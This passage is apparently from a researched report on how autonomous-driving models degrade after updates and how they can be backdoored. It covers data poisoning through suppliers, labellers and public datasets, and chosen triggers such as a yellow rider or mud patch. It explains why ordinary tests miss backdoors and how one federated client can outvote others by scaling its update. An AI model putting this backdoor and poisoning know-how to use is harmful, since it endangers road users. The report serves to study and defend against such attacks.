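*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) described this kind of failure long before it involved school buses. The paper summed up the difficulty as "changing anything changes everything": parts of a learned system can come to rely on one another's errors, so that improving the accuracy of one part makes the whole system worse.

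In *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) measured how severe the effect can be in a driving model with two parts. A perception network compresses camera and lidar data into a compact list of numbers, called a latent representation. A policy network, trained by reinforcement learning, drives using only those numbers.

The researchers trained a second perception network with the same design, sensors and data as the first, changing only the random starting values of its weights. They then connected it to the old policy, which they left unchanged.

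The new network was about as good as the old one at its own task, drawing a map of the scene from above. It scored 0.586, compared with 0.593 for the old one, on a scale where 1 means that the drawn regions match the real ones exactly. But the car's driving score, which starts from the share of the route completed and subtracts for collisions and traffic violations, fell from 98.58 to 34.91. On average, the car completed only 54% of its route.

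Training settles what information the numbers must contain, but not which number holds what. The old network might signal a car ahead with a high value in position 7, and the new one might use position 19, or spread the signal over ten positions. The old policy still brakes according to position 7. (Real representations are much less tidy than this.)

Li and colleagues repaired the connection by translating the new numbers into the old ones, which they call stitching. The simplest stitcher is linear. If z₁ is the old network's output for a scene and z₂ the new network's output for the same scene, it computes

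z₂Aᵀ + b

and chooses the matrix A and the vector b so that the result comes as close as possible to z₁, in squared error, over 2,048 pairs of outputs. This brought the driving score back to 96.00. A small convolutional layer, which mixes the 32 channels of the feature map at each point, brought it to 98.51. The new network had contained the necessary information all along, and the policy had been unable to use it.

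The researchers then tested larger changes. In one, they trained the new perception network for six cameras in new positions; the old network used four. In another, they trained it on nuScenes, a dataset of real streets, and then used it in the simulator. The table lists the driving scores alongside the original system's 98.58.

| What differs in the new perception network | No repair | Policy retrained | Linear stitcher | Convolutional stitcher |
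|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 34.91 | 99.12 | 96.00 | 98.51 |
| Number and position of cameras | 15.31 | 97.56 | 43.79 | 91.19 |
| Training data from real streets | 34.76 | 35.10 | 35.63 | 89.88 |

The camera case comes closest to an ordinary product update. The new network scored 0.601 on its map task, slightly higher than the old one's 0.593, though each used its own set of cameras. An engineer who tested only perception would have approved the update, even though it would have cut the car's driving score by more than four-fifths.

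In the real-streets case, retraining the policy barely helped. The perception network performed poorly in the simulated world, scoring 0.178, so the policy was learning from very poor signals. The convolutional stitcher probably did better because the researchers trained it with labelled maps from the simulator, while the policy learned by trial and error.

In the camera case, the convolutional version of stitching took 0.91 hours, compared with 22.18 hours for retraining, and needed no further driving in the simulator.

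All these driving scores come from a single simulated situation, a right turn without traffic lights followed by a merge into dense traffic, on routes about 300 metres long. Li and colleagues used one type of policy, which they describe as particularly sensitive to mismatched inputs, and don't report how much the scores varied over repeated runs. A difference as small as that between 98.51 and 99.12 may therefore be due to chance, although a fall of 64 points is very unlikely to be. Stitching across two sets of cameras may also be harder in reality, because a simulator can show the same scene to both sets, while a carmaker would have to mount both on one car.

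A mismatch large enough to stop a car from finishing half its routes would show up on the first day of testing, before the company released the update. One that reaches the road must be small or confined to rare situations, as it was with Waymo. A developer can avoid the mismatch by retraining perception and policy together, but must then test every behaviour again.

### How an average hides new failures

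Suppose a company tests an old and a new model on the same 10,000 cases. The old one gets 95% right and the new one 96%. These totals are compatible with the following breakdown:

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 9,300 | 200 | 9,500 |
| Old model wrong | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Total | 9,600 | 400 | 10,000 |

The new model has fixed 300 cases and broken 200. Researchers call a case that goes from right to wrong a negative flip. The negative flip rate (NFR) is the share of all cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong:

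NFR = 200 / 10,000 = 2%

The update corrects 3% of cases and breaks 2%, so accuracy rises by one percentage point. The same gain could come from correcting 1% and breaking none, or from correcting 5% and breaking 4%. With accuracies of 95% before the update and 96% after it, the negative flip rate (NFR), the share of cases that go from right to wrong, can be anywhere from 0 to 4%. If the two models made their mistakes independently, it would be 0.95 × 0.04 = 3.8%.

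In the example, half of the new model's 400 errors are ones that the old model did not make. A new error may be no worse than an old one in a robotaxi, but in a driver-assistance system it carries an extra danger, because the supervising driver has learned from experience where the car needs watching. If the old version took a junction correctly two hundred times, the driver has probably relaxed there. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested a simpler form of this problem. People in the experiments decided when to trust an AI adviser, and an update that made the adviser more accurate could make the person and adviser perform worse together.

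A low NFR is not enough either, because it counts every case equally. If stopped school buses make up one test case in 10,000 and a new version fails all of them, the NFR rises by only 0.01 percentage points. A company has to calculate the rate separately for each kind of situation, which it can do only for situations someone has thought of.

An image of a pedestrian has one right label, but several paths past a parked van may be equally good, so a new path is not necessarily a negative flip. Testers have to decide what counts as a failure, such as a collision or an illegal pass. They must also keep the test's correct answers current, or the test will record a negative flip when a model correctly follows a new traffic rule.

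Developers can train against negative flips directly. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2021) proposed a method for image classifiers in *Positive-Congruent Training*. The new model learns from the correct labels as usual, and pays a penalty for departing from the old model's output. For each training example the penalty has the weight

α + β × (1 if the old model was right, otherwise 0)

With a large β, the new model stays close to the old one where the old one was right and is freer to differ where it was wrong. Ordinary distillation would also pass on the old model's mistakes. Using an ensemble of several networks as the reference model reduced negative flips further. That makes sense if many flips come from chance differences in training, such as the random starting weights in the stitching experiment, because averaging partly cancels them out.

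*MUSCLE* (2024), by Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, applied the idea to language models and reduced negative flips between two generations of Meta's Llama models by up to 40%. These results are for labelled images and text tasks. It is less certain that such a penalty would preserve rare driving behaviour, because it works only on the examples in the training set. If none of them contains a stopped school bus next to a waiting robotaxi, the penalty does not protect the old response to that situation.

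### Forgetting

A model can also lose a skill because its developers taught it another. In *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* (1989), McCloskey and Cohen trained a small network on sums involving the number one until it had learned them, then on sums involving the number two. As it learned the second set, it stopped answering the first set correctly. This is now usually called catastrophic forgetting.

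A single weight, w, is enough to show the cause. Suppose the best value of w is 2 for old examples and 3 for new ones, and the error is the squared distance from the best value. Training on the new examples alone moves w to 3. The error on the old examples rises from 0 to 1, but the training procedure doesn't detect this because it no longer includes those examples. A large network has millions of weights and usually some setting that works for both tasks, but training on new data alone does nothing to steer the weights toward it.

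The obvious remedy, called replay, is to train on old examples along with the new ones. Fleet data make this harder because companies favour recordings in which the current model drove badly, so examples of what it already does well become rarer in each new batch unless someone deliberately adds them back. Established developers surely keep large stocks of older recordings, but they still have to choose the proportions, and replay does not protect skills that nobody thought to include.

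A second remedy penalises changes to important weights. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) introduced the best-known version, elastic weight consolidation, in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*. Training minimises

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here L_new is the error on the new task, θᵢ is a weight and θᵢ* is its value after the old task. Fᵢ estimates how strongly the old task depends on that weight, and developers set λ according to how much they want to preserve the old task. Weights that the old task hardly used can change freely, but changing important ones adds a large penalty. In the one-weight example, a penalty as strong as the new error leaves w at 2.5, which is wrong for both tasks. The method needs enough weights that the old task hardly uses to work well. Kirkpatrick and colleagues demonstrated it on handwritten digits and a series of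 Atari games, not on driving.

Freezing the entire old network and training only an added component, as Shoeb and colleagues did for new kinds of object, prevents forgetting within the frozen part. Driving can still get worse, because the planner may respond badly when the added component sends it a category of object it has never received before.

It is very hard for people outside the company to tell forgetting from a clash between parts. Waymo's account of the school-bus fault suggests a clash, because the priority-vehicle features were still working and responding to new predictions. If Waymo had reported only that its cars had started passing school buses after an update, forgetting would have seemed just as plausible. The remedies differ. More recordings of school buses would help a network that had forgotten them, but might not change a rule that makes the car clear the way.

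### An update fault that nobody trained

Some updates make driving worse for reasons unrelated to machine learning. In October 2021 Tesla sent customers version 10.3 of FSD Beta, the test version of its driver-assistance system, and withdrew it within about a day. Drivers had reported false warnings of a collision ahead, and some cars braked hard for no reason. Elon Musk announced that the company was temporarily going back to version 10.2.

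Tesla then recalled 11,704 cars. It told NHTSA that communication between two chips in the car's computer could break down, making the neural networks that process the video run less consistently. The system then misjudged the speed of nearby vehicles, which set off the warnings and the emergency brakes. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries.

The fault was in the system that ran the network, so retraining the network would have been useless. A driver would still have seen what looked like a bad model. Engineers could find the broken connection, repair it and test the repair directly. Waymo had no such direct test, because neither the new predictions nor the old priority-vehicle rule was faulty on its own.

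Tesla also discovered its problem within hours, while Waymo took weeks, probably largely because Tesla's fault appeared more often. A driver notices at once when the car brakes for no reason on an ordinary road, whereas an empty robotaxi has to meet a school bus at the right moment for the fault to appear, and then somebody has to notice it.

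## How can someone corrupt a driving model through its training data?

Waymo and Tesla broke their own software by accident, but an attacker can corrupt a driving model deliberately by poisoning its training data. The developer unknowingly trains the model on the altered data, and the next over-the-air update installs the corrupted model in the fleet, so the attacker doesn't have to break into a car.

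A poisoner uses training data to add a new weakness to a model, perhaps months before anyone exploits that weakness. This differs from the attacks in which researchers put stickers on a stop sign to make a finished model misread it, which rely on a weakness the model already has.

The weakness researchers study most is the backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a signal the attacker chose, called the trigger. The trigger might be a roadside object or the way another car moves. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples the attacker has altered or added.

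### Who could do it, and where?

A supplier that trains all or part of the driving model has the most control, because it chooses the data, the labels and the training method, and the carmaker may receive only the finished weights. An insider at the developer has less freedom because colleagues may review their work, but they may be able to edit stored recordings and probably know which checks the data must pass.

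Developers also use models that other people have trained. They may download a network trained on a huge collection of video, then fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own recordings. *BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026) lists open-source models, external driving logs and third-party training pipelines as possible entry points for an attack. An attacker who publishes a pretrained model controls its weights completely but not how developers later change them, so the backdoor has to survive fine-tuning.

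A labelling contractor could corrupt a driving model because it sees the recordings and supplies their labels, though it usually doesn't know what kind of network the customer will train. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025) chose this attacker for their experiment in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* because outside labelling is so common. The makers of the nuScenes and PandaSet datasets credit Scale AI with the labelling, and the makers of BDD100K used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. (Chen and colleagues do not accuse either of tampering.) Their imagined contractor can also add recordings and change the rewards used in training, which someone who draws boxes around cars normally couldn't do. Where software does the labelling, as it increasingly does at Waymo, an attacker could also target the labelling model.

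An attacker can poison a public dataset by editing the copy that developers download. Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* that this requires only minimal editing access and no access to the models later trained on the data. Robotaxi companies presumably rely on public datasets much less than university researchers do, but even a company with a large fleet may use outside material, as Tesla did with internet videos.

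An attacker who stages a scene for passing cars has the least control over the training data. They can put a strange object beside a road, but the company's software selects which recordings to keep, and its labellers label them. The attacker therefore needs a scene that does harm even when it is labelled correctly. Fleet software looks for unusual events, so it is more likely to keep a staged scene than an ordinary one, and a person is also more likely to look at it.

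If cars do part of the training themselves, a hacked car can also send corrupted model changes to the server.

After an attacker puts a backdoor into the model, someone must still show the trigger to a car when the wrong response would be dangerous. That person has to be near the car or know where it will drive.

### The attacker's problem has two levels

The developer looks for the weights θ that give the lowest error L on the training data. If D is the honest data and P the poisoned examples, training produces

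θ\*(P) = argmin L(θ; D ∪ P), taken over θ

The attacker cannot set θ and can only choose P. Let A(θ) be low when a model does what the attacker wants and still drives normally the rest of the time. The attacker's problem is then

minimise A(θ\*(P)) over P, with P at most a share ε of all the training data

where ε is the highest poisoning rate the attacker can manage. One optimisation sits inside the other. To find out exactly how good a particular P is, the attacker would have to train the whole driving model on it, then change P and train again.

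A very small model shows what the attacker can achieve. Suppose it learns one number, the gap in seconds to keep from the car in front, by minimising squared error over 950 honest examples of 2.0 seconds and 50 poisoned ones. The best fit is the average. If the attacker labels all 50 with a gap of zero, the model learns

0.95 × 2.0 + 0.05 × 0 = 1.9 seconds

The attacker has used the most extreme value possible and has shortened the gap by only 5%.

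Now suppose the model also takes as input whether a yellow sign is present (t = 1) or absent (t = 0), and predicts a gap of a + bt. None of the honest examples contains the sign, but the attacker puts it in all 50 poisoned examples and labels them 0.5 seconds. The best fit is a = 2.0 and b = −1.5, which matches every example exactly. The model still predicts the 2.0-second gap it would have learned from honest data, except when the sign is present, when it predicts 0.5 seconds. A single poisoned example would have had the same effect, because the honest examples all have t = 0 and so don't constrain b.

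If 50 honest examples had also contained the sign, correctly labelled 2.0 seconds, the model would have learned a gap of 1.25 seconds for scenes with the sign. In this model, the backdoor's strength depends on the poisoned examples' share of those containing the trigger, not on their share of all examples. An attacker therefore wants a trigger that is rare in honest data. Real networks are harder to poison because they must first pick the trigger out of a large image, and a handful of examples may be too few for that.

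Researchers rarely solve the two-level problem directly. *Poisoning the Pixels* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who does not know the developer's network, and who therefore trains a substitute on similar data and looks for the trigger that works best on it. Three different substitute networks produced largely the same trigger. Other researchers skip the optimisation and choose a trigger themselves. Kalra and colleagues used a red square, Shuai and colleagues used a delivery rider in yellow, and both relied on ordinary training to link the trigger to the behaviour the attacker wanted.

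### Three aims and two kinds of label

Attackers can aim for general degradation, which makes the model worse at everything, for example by labelling the gaps as zero. Doing much damage this way takes a lot of poisoned data, and the damage lowers the test score, so the developer has a fair chance of noticing before release.

An attacker might want a narrower, targeted error, where the model misreads one type of vehicle or mishandles one junction every time, without any trigger. Tests will reveal the error if they include that vehicle or junction. A backdoor is harder to find because the model handles the same junction correctly until the trigger appears, and testers do not know what the trigger is.

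Whether poisoning creates a backdoor or degrades driving in general depends partly on how much data the attacker alters. Kalra and colleagues put their red square into a growing share of the images in which a demonstration driver accelerated. Driving stayed about as good as before until the share passed 70% to 80%, then collapsed when every such image had the square, presumably because the model had learned to accelerate mainly in response to the square.

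Poisoning methods also differ in what they do to the labels. The simplest method adds a trigger to an image and changes its label, for instance by labeling a clearly marked road as having no lane lines. A reviewer who carefully compares the image with the label can see the mistake.

In clean-label poisoning, every label is correct. Kalra and colleagues added the red square only to images in which accelerating was correct, without changing the recorded action. The model learns to associate the square with accelerating and later accelerates when the square appears in a bend. A reviewer would find no wrong labels, although the square might look odd. Someone staging scenes on the road would have to use this kind of poisoning because they do not control the labels.

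*BadDreamer* falls between the two. Its training examples are short clips whose later frames serve as the right answer for the earlier ones. Shuai and colleagues inserted a rider into the first four frames and left the next four, real footage of a clear road, untouched. Those later frames would pass any check for faked answers, but they are the wrong continuation for a scene with a rider in it. Anyone watching the eight frames in order would see the rider disappear.

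### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

Let q be the share of test cases that contain the trigger. The measured score is

(1 − q) × (score without the trigger) + q × (score with the trigger)

If q is zero, the test cannot reveal the backdoor. If q is tiny, the failure barely changes the average, as can happen with stopped school buses. Testers could think of trying a school bus, but a trigger is harder to guess because it can be any object, colour or movement, and it may work only in combination with something else. Zhang and colleagues built a backdoor that made a model misclassify a car only if the car was red and carried the trigger.

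A backdoored model can score higher than a clean one on a test set split off at random from the same data as the training set. If an attacker poisoned 5% of the full dataset with changed labels before the split, about 5% of the test set is poisoned too. The backdoored model's answers to those cases match the changed labels and count as correct, so it could score nearly five percentage points higher than a clean model. A test set from a separate, trusted source avoids this problem, but it cannot reveal the backdoor unless it contains the trigger.

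Researchers in a laboratory can easily compare a poisoned model with a clean one because they train both. A developer who does not know about the poisoning has no clean copy. The best substitute is the previous version, but it usually differs in many other ways and may have been trained on the same poisoned data.

### What the experiments found

The table gives the main results of four experiments. The success rates measure different things, so a higher figure does not mean a more dangerous attack.

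| Study | Victim and setting | Poisoning rate | Trigger | Success rate | Clean performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuai and colleagues | Video prediction model and planner, on recorded drives | 5% | Delivery rider in yellow | 86.2% (12.5% without poisoning) | Path error 37.2 before, 33.8 after (lower is better) |
| Lane detection study | Four lane detectors, on recorded city images | 10% | Patch of mud | 66.5% to 76.4% | Accuracy down 0.8 to 3.1 points |
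| Zhang and colleagues | Three image-labelling networks, on recorded street images | A small share | Faint circles or triangles | 90.5% to 98.4% | Score down by up to 0.10 on a scale of 0 to 1 |
| Kalra and colleagues | Small network that imitates a driver, in a racing game | 2.3% | Red square, 3 by 3 pixels | 96.5% (30.8% without poisoning) | Game score 841 before, 839 after |

#### A rider who disappears

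Shuai and colleagues attacked a world model, a network that predicts the next frames of a video from the previous ones. In the open-source system they used, a second network, the planner, uses the world model's internal representation of the future to choose a path. The researchers fine-tuned the world model on nuScenes clips, some of which contained the inserted rider, then froze it and trained the planner only on clean data.

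The world model learned to predict that oncoming riders in yellow would disappear. When such a rider appeared in all four observed frames, the model left the rider out of all four predicted frames in 92.5% of cases. In 90.3% of cases, the planner continued forward when it should have slowed or yielded. Both errors occurred in 86.2% of cases, which is the end-to-end success rate. Halving the amount of poisoned data lowered this rate to 70.0%.

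The planner's own training data was not poisoned, but the planner still drove on in 93% of the cases where the poisoned world model erased the rider (86.2 divided by 92.5). In a driving system built from several networks, inspecting one network's training data therefore does not protect it from poisoned data in another's.

The clean system also failed 12.5% of the time, so the attack raised an existing failure rate about sevenfold. Nearly all of the main percentages are multiples of 1/80, which suggests a test of about 80 clips. If so, the 95% confidence interval around 86.2% runs from roughly 77% to 92%, which is wide but far above the clean system's rate.

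Look-alikes also set off the full failure, a rider in blue in 24.6% of cases and a yellow bicycle in 31.4%. Shuai and colleagues take this as evidence that the backdoor is specific to the yellow rider, and it does respond to that rider far more often. But a car that ignored a quarter of riders in blue would be dangerous in ordinary traffic, and a test with enough riders might expose the problem. The clean system's failure rate on the look-alikes would show how many of these failures the poisoning caused. Its 12.5% failure rate is for the yellow rider, so it gives only a rough idea.

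The riders in the test were also edited into the footage, using the same methods as in training. The model may have learned to recognise traces of the editing as well as the rider, so a real person in a yellow jacket might have less effect. The experiment tested one driving system on recorded clips, so no car, real or simulated, drove the planned paths.

#### Mud and traffic cones

*Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (Liao, Cao and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a road test. Its lead author works partly in a laboratory at the carmaker Changan. The researchers used an image generator to add a small patch of mud to 10% of the training images and changed the labels so that the lane lines disappeared, moved sideways by 60 pixels or turned by 9 degrees.

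On city images from the CULane dataset, the average success rate over these three changes ranged from 66.5% to 76.4%, depending on the detector. For two of the changes, success means that a point on a predicted lane line lies close to where the attacker wanted it. The same detectors place only about 70% to 86% of points correctly on clean images, so several followed the attacker's false lines about as well as real ones. On TuSimple, an easier dataset of motorway images, the range was 80.7% to 95.4%.

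Liao and colleagues assume that the attacker has the training set and knows which detector the victim will use. They used that knowledge to put the mud where the network was most sensitive, but placing it at random lowered the average success rate by only about three points for one detector and six for another. Access to the training data seems to matter much more than knowledge of the network.

For the physical test, the researchers put two kinds of traffic cone in four places closed to traffic and took 100 photographs by day and night. The backdoor, which was meant to make the detector shift the lane lines sideways, had a success rate of 57%. Simulated rain, blur or objects blocking the view reduced this to between 45% and 49%. Real objects can therefore activate this kind of backdoor, at least in still images. The test did not include a moving car, whose planner might either reject a lane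 that suddenly jumped sideways or steer towards it.

#### Pixels with the wrong name

Semantic segmentation gives every pixel in an image a label such as "road", "car" or "person". Zhang and colleagues trained networks to mislabel cars as people, cars as road, road as cars, or pavement as road when a trigger was present. On the driving dataset BDD100K, the attacks had success rates of 90.5% to 98.4%, measured over the targeted parts of the image.

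The effect on clean images depended heavily on the network, so only some backdoored models pass ordinary tests. ConvNeXt-T, the most modern of the three, lost at most 0.006 from a score of 0.632. PSPNet, an older design, fell from 0.589 to 0.491 in the worst case, which a developer with a good reference model should notice.

Success also varied by the kind of object the attacker wanted to erase. With "road" as the false label, the success rate was 94% for cars, 75% for people, 41% for riders and 1% for trains. Zhang and colleagues attribute the low rate for trains to how few the dataset contains. An attacker can find plenty of cars to alter in street images, but may find too few examples of rare objects, including many that a driving model already handles badly.

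The trigger's position also mattered. The model missed the car in 94% of cases when the trigger was in the centre of the car, and in 70% when it was elsewhere in the image. Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker could print the trigger as a sticker, but these figures come from edited images.

#### The moment of the trigger

Behavioural cloning trains a network to copy the actions in recorded demonstrations, much as some driving models learn from human drivers. Kalra and colleagues trained such a network to play a simple racing game with five possible actions. They added a red square to 5% of the training images labelled "gas", or 2.3% of all the training images. The network then chose "gas" 96.5% of the time when the square was present, but its game score hardly changed when the square was absent.

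The timing of an attack matters, because pressing the accelerator on a straight road may do no harm. Kalra and colleagues tested this by allowing an attacker to show the square 100 times during a run. Showing it at random moments lowered the average score from 833 to 795. When they instead chose moments when the network was almost certain that it should do something other than accelerate, the average fell to −4,732. The difference is large even though the second estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of about 1,179.

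Choosing such moments required access to the network's output probabilities, which an attacker at the roadside would not have. The attacker might still guess that a sharp bend or a red light is a good place for the trigger. A backdoor's success rate is therefore a poor guide to how many crashes it would cause, because that depends on where the attacker can put the trigger and whether another system in the car, such as automatic emergency braking, intervenes.

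#### Other cars as the trigger

Chen and colleagues used the movement of other vehicles as the trigger, rather than a sticker or object. For example, when two cars overtook the victim vehicle at the same time, one on each side, it would turn sharply left.

The researchers attacked five driving agents trained by offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed log of situations, actions and rewards rather than by trial and error. In the poisoned part of the log, they added the overtaking manoeuvre, replaced the agent's action with a wrong one and changed the reward to favour it. They generated the manoeuvres in the MetaDrive simulator and checked each against a formal description of where the cars had to be and when.

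At first, a single overtaking car could also set off the backdoor, because it looked so similar to the intended trigger. The researchers fixed this by adding near-misses to the training data, such as one car overtaking, each paired with the correct action. The same method might make *BadDreamer* ignore riders in blue. Accidental triggering may therefore expose only attackers who skip this step.

Chen and colleagues report that the attack worked on all five agents. But the agents received a list of numbers describing their own motion and their surroundings, which makes a pattern of movement much easier to recognise than in raw camera images. It is less clear whether a network trained on video would learn such a trigger from a small share of its data.

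### Has it happened?

As of January 2026, European authorities knew of no attack aimed directly at a vehicle's onboard AI, according to the NIS Cooperation Group's *Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026). The group brings together the EU's member states, the European Commission and the EU's cybersecurity agency.

The group nevertheless put manipulation during training among its top 14 risks, out of 107. The scenario is a backdoor attack in which a hostile country uses the training phase to change how an automated driving or driver-assistance system works. The system then behaves unexpectedly in certain situations abroad, for example by misreading the road at a specific moment or after a specific command.

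National experts listed the risks, then rated each one for impact and likelihood. The 14 "top risks" are those rated "critical" for impact and "medium" for likelihood, the highest combination that any risk received. The group did not rank the 14 against one another. The ratings are expert judgements that are not based on incident counts, and "medium" does not correspond to a probability per year.

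The evidence for this risk is also weaker than its place on the list suggests. In the discussion of attacks on driving AI, the group cites stickers on road signs, projected images of pedestrians and false lidar signals, all of which fool a model that has already been trained. These attacks show that driving models make exploitable mistakes, but not that anyone can plant a chosen mistake through the training data. The poisoning experiments would have been better support.

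The group bases its argument mainly on who supplies the technology. It accepts that a manufacturer would normally avoid sabotaging its own cars because of the legal consequences and reputational damage, but a government could force a supplier to do it anyway. The group calls such weaponisation "not highly likely" and a "black swan", which seems inconsistent with a likelihood of "medium".

A supplier under that kind of pressure might choose ordinary malicious code over poisoning, because it could switch a car off more reliably than a backdoor in a neural network. Two of the other top risks concern a manufacturer or major supplier forced to hide malicious hardware, software or updates in its products, and the group notes that manufacturers themselves verify what their updates contain. Poisoning is easier to deny, because a backdoor is spread over millions of weights and its effect looks like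 an ordinary perception error, whereas investigators can read a line of code that disables the brakes on command.

For the same reason, the lack of recorded attacks is only weak evidence that none has taken place, although nothing described here is evidence that a poisoned model is on the road. The group says an attack on onboard AI would be hard to prove and attribute. If a car failed to yield to a rider in a yellow jacket, investigators would probably look first at the lighting, the sensors and the latest update.

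#### Would it work on a carmaker's own data?

There is good reason to doubt that the laboratory results apply to commercial fleets. The experiments used public datasets or simulators, and in those that give a rate, the attacker altered 2.3% to 10% of the data. A large developer has far more data and does not publish it. Tesla's fleet reportedly does 500 years of driving a day, so 5% of one day's output would be 25 years of staged driving.

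The developer trains on only a small selection of those recordings, but an attacker would still find it hard to poison a large share of them. At the 5% rate, *BadDreamer* used about 1,700 poisoned clips in each pass through the training data. In a hypothetical training set of ten million clips, 1,700 would be 0.017%, which is lower than any rate behind the results in the table.

It is unclear how much the percentage of poisoned examples matters. In the small model of following gaps, the number of honest examples without the yellow sign made no difference to the backdoor. If large networks behave similarly, 1,700 clips with a rare trigger could be enough even in a much larger dataset, but if the trigger must appear in a certain share of all examples, the attack would fail. Kalra et al. and Shuai et al. varied the poisoning rate while keeping the dataset the same size, so their results don't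 show which is true.

The dataset an attacker has to poison may also be smaller than the fleet's archive. Shuai and colleagues poisoned only the fine-tuning stage, which used 28,130 clips. A company that wants to correct how its cars behave around school buses, for example, may collect a few thousand clips and give them extra weight. An attacker who could add clips to that batch would need far fewer of them.

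There are strong reasons to doubt that someone could corrupt a driving model by staging scenes at the roadside. They would need many recordings of a rare trigger, the company would have to happen to select them all, and the model would have to learn the wrong lesson from correct labels. Kalra and colleagues achieved clean-label poisoning with a square in exactly the same place in every image, but a camera on a moving car would not see a roadside trigger in the same place each time.

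The doubts are much weaker for a contractor, an insider or a supplier. A contractor who labels a tenth of a dataset can alter that tenth, and secrecy does not stop people who already have access. It is still uncertain whether the backdoor would survive later stages of training. For example, the trigger might never appear in the data used to distill Waymo's onboard student models. Further training on clean data can also weaken a backdoor, though often only partly.

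A carmaker could answer much of this by poisoning a copy of its own training set. It would keep the number of altered clips fixed, add more and more clean data, and publish the amount at which the backdoor stopped working.

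## What changes when the cars themselves do part of the training?

In the attacks described so far, the developer trained the model and the attacker had to get bad examples into the developer's data. Federated learning moves part of the training into the vehicles. Each car trains a copy of the model on its own recordings and sends only the resulting changes to a server, which combines them. An attacker who controls one car can send the server a corrupted change directly.

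Researchers are interested in federated learning because recordings can stay in the car. *FedTrident* (Liu and Papadimitratos, 2026) cites privacy laws that restrict the collection of personal data, the cost of storing and processing the data centrally, and the bandwidth needed to upload raw images. A single car also records only a narrow range of roads and weather, so a model trained on its recordings alone would do badly elsewhere.

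### One round with ten cars

The server starts a round by sending the current weights to a group of cars. Each car trains on its own data for a while and sends back its new weights. The server then averages them, counting a car with more data more heavily. Kumar, Ebbrecht and colleagues, in *SecFedDrive* (2024), write this step, known as federated averaging, as

w_new = (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + … + n_K w_K) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_K)

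where w₁ is the set of weights from car 1, n₁ is the number of examples it trained on, and K is the number of cars. The server sends out w_new and the next round begins. Because all the cars start a round with the same weights, averaging their weights gives the same result as averaging their changes.

Suppose ten cars have equal amounts of data, and take a single weight. Nine honest cars find that it should rise by 0.1, while the tenth belongs to an attacker who wants it to fall by 0.5. If the attacker simply sends −0.5, the average change is

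(9 × 0.1 − 0.5) / 10 = 0.04

and the weight still rises. But the attacker can work backwards from the average. Sending −5.9 gives

(9 × 0.1 − 5.9) / 10 = −0.5

which is exactly what the attacker wanted. One car has outvoted nine by sending a change 59 times as large as theirs.

The server can easily refuse such a large change. If it limits every change to 0.2 in either direction, the average is 0.07, so the attacker slows the learning but does not reverse it. The attacker could instead lie about how much data it has. If the honest cars have 100 examples each and the attacker claims 4,500, an ordinary-looking change of −0.5 moves the average to −0.4. The server therefore has to limit each car's weight in the average as well as the size of its change.

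### Why the server can't just check the data

The server never receives the recordings, so it cannot compare the images with their labels. Each car's update is a long list of numbers, and a car that labelled a rough road as smooth sends the same kind of list as one that labelled it correctly. A digital signature confirms which car sent the update, but a hacked car can still sign it.

The server can test an update on its own images. This works well against an attacker who makes the model worse at everything, but it is no more likely than any other ordinary test to reveal a backdoor. Some federated systems also encrypt the updates so that the server sees only their sum, because a single update can reveal something about the recordings it was computed from. *FedWM-Guard* (Liu and Papadimitratos, 2026) lists combining this kind of privacy with checks on individual cars as an open problem.

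Uncompromised cars send unusual updates too. A car that spends January in northern Norway will change the model differently from one in Seville, and a car with a poor connection may send an update based on weights that are several rounds old. If the server rejects every unusual update, the model loses the training on snow, odd junctions and near-misses that made it worth using many cars.

### Averages that resist outliers

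Robust aggregation replaces the plain average with a rule that limits how far a few extreme updates can shift the result. Three simple rules appear in most of the experiments.

The median rule takes the middle value for each weight separately. In the ten-car example it gives 0.1, whether the attacker sends −5.9 or −5,900. The rule works only if more than half of the cars are honest, because attackers who control a majority can set the middle value to any number.

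The trimmed mean discards the b highest and b lowest values for each weight and averages the rest. With b = 1, it also gives 0.1. It can discard the values of at most b attackers at either end, so the server's operator has to guess in advance how many attackers there might be.

Krum, a distance-based rule, compares whole updates instead of single weights. The server adds up the squared distances from each update to its nearest neighbours and uses only the update with the smallest total. With n cars and up to f attackers, it counts the n − f − 2 nearest neighbours. The mathematical guarantee requires n to be greater than 2f + 2, so a group of ten cars can include at most three attackers.

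These limits hold mathematically, but the rules also depend on honest updates resembling one another. Suppose seven honest cars in dry cities send 0.1, two honest cars in a snowy city send 0.9, and the attacker sends −5.9. The honest average is 0.28. The median is 0.1, so the fleet learns nothing from the cars in the snowy city. Krum also picks 0.1. The trimmed mean removes the attacker and one of the snowy-city cars, which leaves 0.2. If the attacker wants the weight to rise, it can send 0.9, the same update the honest cars in the snowy city send.

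In the road-condition experiments in *FedTrident*, malicious cars changed the labels of one class of road to another, for example from "uneven" to "smooth". With no malicious cars, one of the six networks tested put 3.4% of the targeted images in the attacker's false class when judging friction. Under attack, the share was 33.0% with plain averaging, 27.0% with the trimmed mean and 69.3% with Krum. Krum did worse than plain averaging, which offers no defence, probably because the attackers' updates resembled one another while the honest ones were spread out, so an attacker's update could easily look like the most typical.

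### FLStealth and the Off-Track Attack

*Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Garg, Jönsson and colleagues, 2024) tested such rules on a model that uses one camera image to predict a car's path as 17 points along the road ahead. The researchers divided 72,000 images from 14 European countries among 40 simulated cars, four of them malicious. Training ran for 30 rounds, and each car received 60 new images per round. The server picked ten cars at random each round.

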